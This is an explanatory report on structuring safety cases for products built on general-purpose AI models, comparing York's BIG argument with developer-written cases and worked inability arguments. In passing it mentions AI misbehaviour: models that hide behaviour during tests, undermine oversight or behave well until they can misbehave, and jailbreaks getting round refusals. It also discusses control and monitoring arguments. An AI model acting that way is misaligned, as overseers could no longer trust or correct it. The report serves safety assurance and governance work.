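# Arguing separately about a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities in a system safety case

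## What a safety case is and what a general-purpose model adds to it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer or operator, such as a medical device maker or a reactor operator, writes the case, and a regulator or other independent reader checks it for flaws. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the practice first, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

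AI companies have begun to write safety cases too. Unlike reactors, many AI products run on a general-purpose model, which its makers built without one final use in mind and others can adapt to many uses. A firm that builds a product on such a model takes on all of the model's capabilities, including those unrelated to the product. If the model can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, the product may be able to as well. One proposal is to argue about these inherited hazards in a separate part of the safety case. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether that part should exist and who should write it.

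### The parts of a safety case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains a worked example for a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing what "adequately safe" and "routine use" mean, so the author attaches context: definitions of both phrases, the design documents, a list of credible hazards, and details of the patients and the places where they will use the pump. For each hazard, the author then makes a smaller claim, for instance that the pump cannot deliver more than a set dose in an hour, and supports it with evidence such as a test report.

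The SCSC engineers also consider that a patient might alter the pump, in which case the design documents would no longer describe it accurately. They answer that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own consistency checks would very probably reveal it. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater, and a good part of reviewing a safety case is looking for defeaters that the author missed.

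Makers of real pumps write such cases. The FDA (2014), the American regulator of medical devices, recommends including one in applications to sell a new or modified infusion pump. The case has to cover hazards "associated with its intended use within its environment of use" (FDA guidance, reproduced in Chapman, 2015, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*). That phrase is easy to apply to a pump, which has one intended use.

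*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case must argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk and explain why the evidence is enough to show it. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own. The reader starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Safety cases have a long history, but how well they work in practice is less certain than that history might suggest. Habli and his co-authors acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer, and that producing one can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft pointed out. Buhl and her co-authors report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but that there is little good evidence either way.

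### Two notations and the argument module

Safety cases used to consist almost entirely of prose, which made long ones hard to check. Two ways of drawing the argument as a diagram are now common.

Engineers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, explains how several smaller goals support a larger one. For the pump, it might be "argue over each credible hazard". A "solution", drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. Context, justifications and assumptions (statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported) each have their own symbol. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

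Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) is a plainer notation than GSN. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the company that developed the notation, gives it three elements. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An argument node describes the approach that links the claim to its support, and may be omitted where the approach is obvious. An evidence node refers to a report or a document. These elements correspond to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions, so someone who reads GSN can read CAE with little effort. A CAE diagram includes context in the text of the claim, whereas GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which make it easier to find the conditions on which a claim rests. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true, and the same applies to CAE.

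Large safety cases need to be divided into argument modules, self-contained parts whose claims other parts can rely on without repeating the reasoning. If one team argues in a module that the pump's battery will not fail without warning, the author of the main case can cite that claim, and readers can find the reasoning in the battery module. In GSN the citation is an "away goal", an exact copy of a claim supported in another module. Each module also has an interface, a published list of the claims it offers, the claims for which it needs support from elsewhere, and the context of each. When two modules do not fit together directly, another small module, called a "contract", sets out how the claims of one meet the needs of the other.

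Under the GSN rules, however, an author who cites an away goal also asserts that the context of the borrowed claim is consistent with the context of the borrowing argument. That can be false even when each module is faultless by itself. SCSC gives the example of a product whose processor runs at a different speed from the one in the test rig that produced the evidence, and concedes that deciding which details of context to record is extremely difficult for complex systems. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has the same concern about whole safety cases. An operator may submit several for one site, but ONR's guide for its inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), tells them to expect clear interfaces between the cases and a demonstration of safety for the whole undertaking.

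### A laboratory assistant

From here on, this report uses an invented product as its example. A small software firm, the integrator, sells an assistant to chemistry laboratories. A much larger company, the developer, trained the assistant's underlying language model, which it supplies over the internet to thousands of customers. The integrator has added written instructions for the model, a link to each laboratory's stock list and protocols, a calculator and a staff login. Chemists type in questions and get back procedures and quantities.

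The model is what the developer trained. The deployed system is the model together with the software, tools, people and procedures around it, so it includes the stock list, the chemists, their supervisor and the rules about who may open which cupboard. Habli and colleagues stress that AI systems in general are combinations of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators.

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. The laboratory assistant has a similar hazard. Suppose a chemist wants a litre of 0.1 molar hydrochloric acid and has a 12 molar stock solution. The right amount of stock is about 8.3 millilitres, but the assistant gives a figure of 83. The chemist makes up an acid ten times too concentrated, and the next person to use the bottle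 expects it to be dilute.

Safety engineers have good tools for a hazard like this one. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they use prompt words to consider how the system might deviate from its intended function, such as by giving too much, the wrong substance, or nothing when something was due. Fault tree analysis starts from the hazard and works down to its causes, here perhaps a misread unit or an out-of-date entry in the stock list. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault in one component and works up to its effect on the system. The engineers can then design the assistant so that no single fault produces the hazard. The calculator does the arithmetic instead of the model, a range check flags strong acids, and the chemist confirms the figure before pouring.

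Now suppose a user, perhaps an employee or someone with an employee's password, asks the same assistant for help making a toxic agent and gets it. The integrator never meant the product to do this and wrote nothing to enable it. The ability came with the model, and would have been there even if the integrator had built a tool for drafting property contracts.

### Why analysis that starts from a known use falls short

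The tools that dealt with the dilution all start from the system's intended function. A HAZOP team looks for departures from that function, but a model that correctly explains a dangerous synthesis has not departed from it, because the laboratory pays for the model to do chemistry well. To address this problem, McDermid and his co-authors propose extending the idea of a deviation to general-purpose models, though they call the extension speculative. They note that the idea works for conventional systems because the scope of those systems is narrow enough for engineers to define the intended function.

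Practitioners in a newer branch of safety engineering, which developed around self-driving cars, ask whether a system is safe when it works as intended. McDermid and colleagues think this is the closest match to what AI developers do when they measure capabilities. But this approach still depends on the system having a particular intended function, which a general-purpose model lacks.

A fault tree does little better. If the top event is "user obtains a toxic agent", one branch may lead to a safeguard that failed, such as a filter that should have blocked the request, and engineers can study that in the usual way. The remaining branches lead to a person's intentions, skill, money and materials. Habli and his co-authors emphasize these branches, arguing that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm by itself because somebody has to want the harm and have the means to bring it about. The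 integrator can describe its chemists in some detail, but it knows very little about the one customer in ten thousand who means to poison somebody.

Engineers who analysed the model by itself would have to cover every use at once. Car makers have a similar procedure for parts that suppliers design before anyone has settled on the vehicle, and it has not gone smoothly. One of the York authors advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, the rear axle only, or the front wheels singly and the rear pair together. Covering those few layouts took more work than analysing one actual car would have. A general-purpose model has no such short list of uses. Buhl and colleagues note that the operating context for the most capable AI systems will often be a widespread release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways.

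McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing a different category from traditional engineering. Aircraft designers separately treat "particular risks", which are single events that affect many systems. The standard example is an engine that bursts and throws fragments through power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. McDermid and colleagues put Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, which include help with biological threats and automated cyberattacks, in this class, and deny that they are hazards or failure modes in the usual sense. They add that some capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up AI research, could act as a common cause, meaning one underlying fault or condition behind several harms at once. The comparison is useful but limited, because an aircraft engineer already has a design that shows what an engine fragment will hit.

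The setting also affects the inherited hazard. This capability is more dangerous in a laboratory with reagents, glassware and trained staff than in a solicitor's office, even if both use the same model.

### Upstream, downstream and the question of who argues

McDermid and colleagues call the two kinds of work "upstream" and "downstream" safety. Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use for it, including what it can do, whether it might evade human control, and whether it will produce instructions for a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a system where it is used. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the engineers worry about how hard it grips a frail resident who moves unexpectedly. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

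Upstream and downstream work also differ in method. Downstream engineers trace causes, and regulators expect them to produce a safety case before the product goes into service. Upstream researchers run evaluations, which test a model's capabilities, and red teaming, in which experts attack the model to find weaknesses. A downstream target might allow at most one unsafe failure in a million hours, while McDermid and his co-authors found AI developers reporting that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts. McDermid and his co-authors do not call this unacceptable because, they point out, nobody can tell what risk a jailbreak rate amounts to without a context of use.

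The boundary between upstream and downstream is also less clear than the terms suggest. Developers put filters around their models, so the integrator buys a small system that already has its own safeguards. The integrator can then change the model's behaviour by giving it documents to draw on or by training it further.

Habli and colleagues argue that safety depends on context, but also that some capabilities are worrying in any context. McDermid and Habli, with colleagues at York, would accommodate both positions by giving the general-purpose model its own module within a safety case for the whole system. In the laboratory example, the integrator is responsible for the assistant, but it did not train the model and may lack the means for elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The developer can test the model far more thoroughly but has never seen the laboratory. Should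 anyone argue about the toxic agent separately from the wrong dilution, and if so, which company should do it?

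## The view that the model needs its own module within a whole-system case

Engineers at the University of York think the toxic agent needs a separate argument within the safety case for the whole laboratory assistant. They call their design the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the author weighs safety against other ethical aims, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that a reader can trace how the ethical, social and technical claims depend on one another. "Grounded" means that the author follows established safety engineering practice, above all by judging a system in its context and matching the effort to the size of the risk.

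### From a sketch to the BIG argument

The separate module appeared in January 2025, when McDermid and colleagues sketched how upstream and downstream work could serve a single safety case. Their sketch has four modules, one each on ethics, the system, models built for a specific purpose and general-purpose models. It came from a longer paper that Habli and colleagues published later in 2025.

The longer paper responds to a division among people who write safety cases for AI. Engineers had mostly written about narrow systems with a known job, such as software that detects pedestrians. Newer work on the most capable models dealt almost exclusively with large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities and set aside the products that use the models. Habli and colleagues call this newer work essential, but they object that the literature does not explain how to combine the two kinds of argument,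 even though firms are already putting general-purpose models into safety-critical products.

### The ethics argument and the system argument

The BIG argument has an ethics module at the top. Its author argues that the system's benefits, its remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone involved. Habli and colleagues base this module on four principles of medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for autonomy), supported by transparency. The author must also show that nobody has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without getting any benefit. The toxic agent is a clear case of this problem, because chemists who use the assistant run some risk of a wrong dilution but get their work done faster, while a stranger whom a user poisons gets no benefit from it.

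One or more system arguments sit beneath the ethics module, depending on the product. An aviation firm that sells a navigation aid might write one for the equipment on the ground and another for the equipment in the aircraft. The top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The author has to defend this claim both for the conditions the designers planned for and for what happens when the system leaves them.

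The author then turns each hazard into requirements precise enough to test. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that looks for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The engineers therefore required the alert service to locate a fire to within 200 metres, raise the alarm within three hours of its start, and recognise 95 per cent of the fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Another hazard is that a false alarm ties up crews needed elsewhere, so the engineers capped false alarms at 52 a month, the average for an existing service.

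The system argument also lets engineers count protections outside the model. Suppose an AI component keeps a drone stable in flight, and a separate monitor can block any sudden large change of direction before the command reaches the propellers. The component then contributes less to the risk of a collision, so the engineers may not have to prove as much about it. The calculator and range check in the laboratory assistant serve the same purpose.

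### The choice of model module

The next level down concerns the AI model. Here the author chooses between a module for a purpose-specific model, trained and tested for one job, and a module for a general-purpose model.

The top claim in the purpose-specific module is that the model "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The system engineers decide what the model must achieve, and the people who train it have to show that it does. In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, a model recommends treatment for patients with sepsis, including doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can cause serious injury. Clinicians had made a jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses in 3 per cent of 2,160 cases, while the model would have done so in 35 per cent.

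The engineers traced this hazard back into the training. They gave the model the relative change in dose as an extra input, and added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training minimises:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows steadily beyond that. It is scaled by the factor λ, so a change of 1.0 gives a penalty of 0.25λ. After retraining, the model recommended large jumps in 8 per cent of the same cases. A reviewer can trace each step from the patient's injury to the penalty term in the formula.

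The laboratory assistant does not fit neatly under either heading, because the integrator adapted a general-purpose model to one job. Habli and colleagues allow for this with an optional link from the purpose-specific module to the general-purpose one, since purpose-specific models often build on general-purpose ones.

They also put the justification for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in the purpose-specific module, because integrators use RAG to make a general-purpose model more accurate at a particular task. In RAG, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers, which is how the assistant's link to the stock list and protocols works. McDermid and colleagues had written that the justification "should" go in that module, and the later paper softens this to "could".

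Under this scheme, the integrator would deal with the wrong dilution in the system argument and the purpose-specific module, and the toxic agent would go in the general-purpose module. But that depends on the optional link, which GSN marks with a hollow circle and an author may leave out. Leaving it out is sensible for a small image classifier trained from scratch, because there is no general-purpose model behind it. For the laboratory assistant, it would remove the toxic agent from the case altogether, and GSN allows this. It would help to make the link compulsory whenever a product contains a general-purpose model.

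The placement of RAG has a similar weakness. A poisoner could learn what the laboratory has in stock from the same list a chemist uses to choose a bottle. If the integrator examines retrieval only for accuracy, and the developer examines the model without the laboratory's documents, neither examines the model and the documents together.

### The claims inside the general-purpose module

Habli and colleagues adapted the building-block arguments in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) into a single GSN pattern for the general-purpose module. These arguments appeal to the model's inability to cause harm, the controls on it, its trustworthiness or the judgement of an AI adviser.

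The top claim is that "GPAI capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The author supports this claim one capability at a time. The argument for the laboratory's model might have one branch for help with chemical weapons, another for cyberattacks and another for evading human oversight.

An argument of this kind can be no stronger than its list of capabilities, and the same is true of the system argument and its list of hazards. Habli and colleagues mark the list of hazards with a special symbol, which refers to a further argument about how the engineers drew up, reviewed and updated it. A list of capabilities needs at least as much support, because developers may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

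For each capability, the author can then argue either that the model cannot bring about the unacceptable outcome (an inability argument) or that one or more controls reduce the risk. The controls can include the model's own trustworthy behaviour, which the York engineers describe as safety by design, or oversight by "credible AI advisors", which are other AI systems that judge whether the model is safe.

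The argument has a logical gap when it relies on controls. The top claim is that the capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, but a risk may still be large after controls have reduced it. Engineers elsewhere close this gap by setting a tolerable level of risk and showing that the system stays below it. An author using the general-purpose pattern would have to add such a level, and would then be defending a weaker top claim than the pattern's.

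Habli and colleagues insist that the author define the key terms, including "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors". The definition of a credible adviser is especially important because McDermid and colleagues, who include Habli, had earlier called relying on an AI adviser highly questionable. An adviser trained on the same data as the model, they argued, may well have the same failings. The later paper keeps the option open but does not answer this objection, so anyone who relies on an AI adviser would have to answer it.

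The evidence for this module comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming. Habli and colleagues describe, for example, tests that the British and American AI safety institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. The testers looked at biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. The American institute found that jailbreaks could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests. Habli and colleagues comment that a model's technical safeguards are only one of several controls, with others in the surrounding system and in society. An advantage of putting the module inside a larger case is that a poor result against jailbreaks does not determine whether the laboratory assistant is safe, because the author can still point to the staff login, the supervisor and the locked cupboards.

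The general-purpose module is nevertheless the least developed of the four. The University of York's *The BIG Argument*, a guidance page for practitioners, lists three methodologies the design draws on, none of which covers general-purpose models.

| Module | What its author claims | York methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly on everyone involved | Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE) |
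| System | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system engineers allocated to it | Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | None; adapted from Clymer and colleagues |

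### Why the York engineers keep it separate

The main reason for a separate module is that dangerous capabilities resemble particular risks such as an engine burst. McDermid and colleagues cite a case on an Airbus A380 in 2010. Designers who assess the fuel, hydraulics and wiring separately can conclude that each is well protected, and overlook an engine fragment that could cut through all of them.

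Dangerous capabilities can similarly be present in many different products. The firm with the laboratory assistant, a firm that drafts contracts and a firm that plans shipping routes may all rent the same model. If each starts from the hazards of its own product, the contract firm will think about missing clauses and the shipping firm about collisions, and neither is likely to consider nerve agents. A separate module ensures that every firm's safety case covers dangerous capabilities. It also lets the developer make the argument once, with far better evidence than its customers could gather.

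McDermid and colleagues also argue that having two modules would let each regulator concentrate on the part it understands. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency can judge an AI system that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to judge risks outside shipping. National AI regulators could take on those risks and advise the specialist agencies. They could also watch for problems that no single agency would see, such as one fault that disrupts the booking systems for every form of transport at once.

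These are good reasons to treat dangerous capabilities as a separate subject, but they do not show that anyone can finish the argument without knowing the product. McDermid and colleagues themselves say that nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk outside its application. For example, a model that can acquire resources and run copies of itself might use them to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats.

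### What the top claim can mean without a context

The top claim is hard to reconcile with Habli and colleagues' view that a model cannot produce harm by itself. If "cause" refers to the model alone, the claim is true of every model, including one that explains nerve agents to anybody who asks, so a regulator learns nothing from it. If it refers to everything people might do with the model, the author needs to know about every product, every user and every user's supply of reagents, which a developer with thousands of customers does not.

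A developer can reasonably make an inability argument without knowing the specific context in which its model will be used. McDermid and colleagues summarise such an argument as the claim that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. This claim accounts for context by covering all the plausible contexts at once, surely including a chemistry laboratory. If the developer can show that its model lacks the knowledge to help a poisoner even there, the integrator can rely on the result without first describing its customers to the developer.

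Controls are harder to argue for without reference to a specific system. A filter works within a particular arrangement of software, which an integrator may change. The failure rate that is tolerable also depends on who is likely to be asking and what they could do with an answer. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred might be good enough for the contract firm but not for the laboratory.

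Habli and colleagues suggest another reading in their closing remarks. They give hiding behaviour during tests and undermining oversight as examples of capabilities that are worrying in any context. They advise against labelling such behaviour safe or unsafe in the abstract. Instead, they say developers should ensure with high confidence that models do not exhibit it, and engineers should assess the risk as soon as they know where the model will be used. On this reading, the general-purpose module would contain claims about what the model does, which a developer can at least test, and the system argument would cover the consequences.

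This improves on the top claim in the pattern, and it suits both examples, because no customer wants a model that hides its behaviour. It doesn't suit chemistry, because the laboratory pays for a model that can explain how to make things, so the developer cannot simply remove that ability. Somebody has to decide which syntheses the model may explain and to whom, and that decision depends partly on the customer. As the top claim stands, a developer could defend it alone only for a model too weak to be dangerous anywhere, and would need the integrator's help for a stronger one.

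### The requirement that the module lacks

In the purpose-specific module, that help takes the form of a set of requirements. The York method for such models begins with engineers mapping the model's role in the system to the hazards it could contribute to. Habli and colleagues describe no equivalent step for the general-purpose module. Their diagram has an optional link through which the module can support a system argument. But the module's top claim does not refer to any requirement from the system, and they do not explain what the integrator should tell the developer or what should pass along the link.

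In the wildfire example, the engineers had a figure of 95 per cent to test against, which came from an analysis of what happens when the emergency services miss a fire. If a developer finds that its model gives useful help with a dangerous synthesis in one attempt out of 200, the developer has no comparable figure to judge that rate against, and cannot get one by testing the model more thoroughly.

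McDermid and colleagues proposed an extended idea of a deviation that would partly connect upstream research to product engineering. Upstream researchers would identify general ways in which AI models go wrong, such as distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers would then consider how each might show up in a particular product. For a self-driving car, they might ask whether moving from French to German roads could lead it onto an unsafe path. They would check whether the two countries use different signs, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

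That procedure is for accidents. For particular risks, McDermid and colleagues say engineers still need methods for systematically exploring the possible effects, probably with a good deal of automation. So the connection is weakest for the hazards that led them to propose a separate module.

The definition of "unacceptable outcomes" looks like the best place for a repair. The integrator could include in it the outcomes that the ethics and system arguments rule out, such as someone with an ordinary staff login obtaining a workable route to any substance on a named list. The developer could then test the model against them. It could hardly do this for each of its thousands of customers, so it would probably publish a standard set of outcomes and leave each integrator to check whether they were strict enough for its own product. An integrator that found them too lax would have to add its own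 protections or choose another model.

### An early pattern and its critics

Habli and colleagues say that research into safety arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has yet to undergo independent scrutiny. They do not claim that this part of their design is ready for use, and they call for case studies on actual AI systems. Their sepsis example includes a hazard, a change to the training and a measured improvement, whereas their example for the general-purpose module has only test results for a model by itself, with no product around it.

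Some of the sharpest criticism that applies to the module also comes from York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Among other things, they criticize a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering only the stage when a model learns from a large body of data. They argue that development steps affect one another, and that splitting a safety case into components undermines one of its strengths, which is that it lets people evaluate a whole system.

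The general-purpose module stays inside a case for the whole system, and the York engineers want readers to trace its connections to the rest of that case, so this is not quite an objection to modules. It becomes one if those connections are missing. A general-purpose module that receives no requirements from the system and has only an optional link to the rest of the case is close to being a separate case.

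Feakins and colleagues' other, more damaging complaint is that AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests did not turn up anything bad. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but they base the case for an aircraft's safety mainly on the engineering decisions they made along the way. An AI developer could reason similarly about dangerous capabilities, for example by altering the training to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons. But the evidence that Habli and colleagues list for the general-purpose module consists mostly of evaluations, audits and red teaming, all of which examine an already trained model. Their purpose-specific module also covers the choice of data and the training. They concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest aims to achieve with the most capable models, given how companies develop them,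 and suggest applying the principle instead to how people use the model in a particular product.

An integrator is poorly placed to supply what is missing, particularly if it rents a closed model whose inner workings the developer doesn't disclose. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, build on the BIG argument for engineers in this position. They note that general-purpose models are already entering safety-critical systems, including clinical conversational assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They argue that the development of such models is so complex that it can exceed the bounds of established methods, which depend on a specific context. They set out upstream and downstream considerations for integrators and present the difficulties as open problems. Habli is an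 author of all four York papers, so the independent scrutiny that he and his colleagues asked for would have to come from someone else.

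## The view that the developer should make a case for the model itself

The York engineers would fit the developer's argument into someone else's safety case. Other researchers want the developer to write a complete case of its own before it releases a model. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, sets out the arguments such a case could use. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, described what the case should contain and who might read it. Researchers from the centre and from what is now the British government's AI Security Institute also worked through an example about cyberattacks.

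On this view, the firm that sells the laboratory assistant would rent a model that already had a safety case, and the developer would have dealt with the toxic agent before the firm started work.

### Deployment as the scope of the claim

These researchers accept that nobody can call a model safe without saying how people will use it. Buhl and colleagues treat that use as the scope of the developer's claim, the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer describes the model and its safeguards, who will have access and by what route, how long the case stays valid, and which later changes would require a new one.

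They sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. An AI assistant watches for breaches of the usage policy and reports them to a member of staff. The developer allows for some further training and for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software they build around it. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The laboratory would not appear by name, because it would be one of a very large number of customers whose behaviour the developer has tried to allow for.

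Clymer and colleagues define the system under assessment more broadly, as a "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and people, including the contractors who review suspicious outputs. The developer describes the macrosystem and its setting, lists the outcomes it must not cause, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. The developer then examines small parts, such as one copy of the model with the filter that checks its answers, before considering what the parts could do together. One sample assumption is that companies allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) will obey the terms of service. The laboratory firm would be one of these companies, so the developer would have to justify assuming its good conduct, whereas in York's design the firm writes the main argument.

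There is no agreement on how safe a model has to be. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during the "deployment window", the period that the case covers, and suggest that a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a window of one year, the first figure is 10,000 times the second. Both are only illustrations, but a developer could easily meet the first limit and still far exceed the second.

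### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues explain their four types of argument by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), or he may be in jail (control). He may be free and able to steal but not the sort of person who does (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may have assured us that the diamond is safe (deference).

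The comparison with a robber works best for a model that acts on its own. In the laboratory, the would-be robber is a person who asks the model for help. The developer could argue that the model doesn't know how to help, that someone checks its answers before the person receives them, that it refuses harmful requests, or that another, credible model vouches for it.

To make an inability argument about the toxic agent, the developer would first ask specialists how someone could use the model, without any safeguards, to produce the agent. The specialists would then design proxy tasks, which are harmless tests that a model would have to pass if it could help produce the agent, such as a set of questions about weapon development. The developer would fine-tune the model on examples of the tasks done well and show that it still failed.

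Besides that result, the developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand well when this is true. The model must also remain incapable throughout the deployment window, even if people find better ways of using it. And the specialists must be roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies, although they will inevitably miss some. Clymer and colleagues address these doubts with a margin of safety. If a model cannot manage even much easier versions of the task, a few missed strategies are unlikely to make it dangerous.

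A control argument has the same structure, except that the developer leaves its restrictions in place. The model could help a poisoner if measures such as monitoring didn't stop it. The developer assumes that some users will try the best strategy available to them and shows that they would fail. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run it without the restrictions.

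In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm but reliably behaves as intended, for instance by refusing dangerous requests even when users try to jailbreak it. But users may collectively search much harder for jailbreaks than the testers did, and a request that causes a disastrous answer may be too rare to come up in testing. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that answering these doubts would probably require fundamental advances in research. They considered the AI systems of 2024 far too unreliable for deference, which requires an AI adviser whose judgements are at least as good as human experts'.

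They expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but doubted that inability arguments would last. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities that developers test for.

### A worked inability argument about cyberattacks

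*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full inability argument in CAE notation. Developers had been publishing test results and implying that their models were therefore safe, and Goemans and colleagues wanted to make explicit the reasoning that connected the results to that conclusion.

The developer starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the one that Goemans and colleagues develop, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure. The developer assesses whether the model would give this person enough uplift to reach a set limit, the ability of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who is the next kind of attacker up. Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. The developer then chooses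 proxy tasks, decides on the settings in which to test the model, and reports the results.

| Claim, from the top down | What has to be true for the next claim to support it |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable risk | The list of risk areas is complete, and risks that are acceptable singly remain acceptable together |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Every cyberattack is either of a known kind or a novel kind |
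| It poses no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack | The author has chosen the right risk models |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The proxy tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks |
| It scores no higher than an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities in the proxy tasks | The test settings match the ways an attacker might use the model |
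| It scores no higher in an automated test with human oversight | The testers brought out the model's full ability and made no serious errors |
| Evidence: the test results, with an independent review | |

The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Software can do the marking because the model either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but they note that volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. They also warn that a company keen to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly.

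The setting matters because an attacker might ask the model for advice in a chat window, or might connect it to tools and let it carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues want separate tests for the model with tools, since a skilled attacker could build something more capable than the chat version. To estimate what the most skilled attackers could do, testers should keep trying new prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a government with a private database of software flaws might fine-tune the model better than the testers can. Stricter pass marks give some protection against this.

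Every assumption in the right-hand column is open to challenge except the second, which is true by definition. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later authors might assign probabilities instead. If each of the five open assumptions had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A false assumption wouldn't make the model dangerous, but the developer would no longer have shown that it was safe.

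The choice of risk models is one of the weaker steps. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. That inference is safer for people than for models, which may fail at something a novice finds simple and succeed at something most experts find hard. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template measures skill rather than volume. A model that let one competent criminal attack a hundred companies instead of one might pass every test in this branch.

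A developer could adapt the template to the toxic agent. The attacker would be a laboratory employee with some chemistry training, and the method would be planning a synthesis. The test setting might be the hardest part, because the developer would need a realistic substitute for the laboratory's stock list and protocols.

### Why the developer is well placed

Only the developer can produce most of this evidence, since a firm that rents a model can fine-tune it only as far as the developer allows. Buhl and colleagues add that expertise in AI is concentrated in the companies that build the most capable models. These companies learn about a new model before anyone else, and some of what they know would be hard to share even if the law required it.

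If someone sought help with a poison through three products built on the model, each firm would see a few odd questions, while the developer might be able to connect them. The developer can also act on what it finds by retraining the model, changing its safeguards or withdrawing it.

A successful inability argument would hold even if the developer published the weights, and customers would not each need to employ a specialist in nerve agents. A few large companies would pay for the testing, and Buhl and colleagues think they can afford it.

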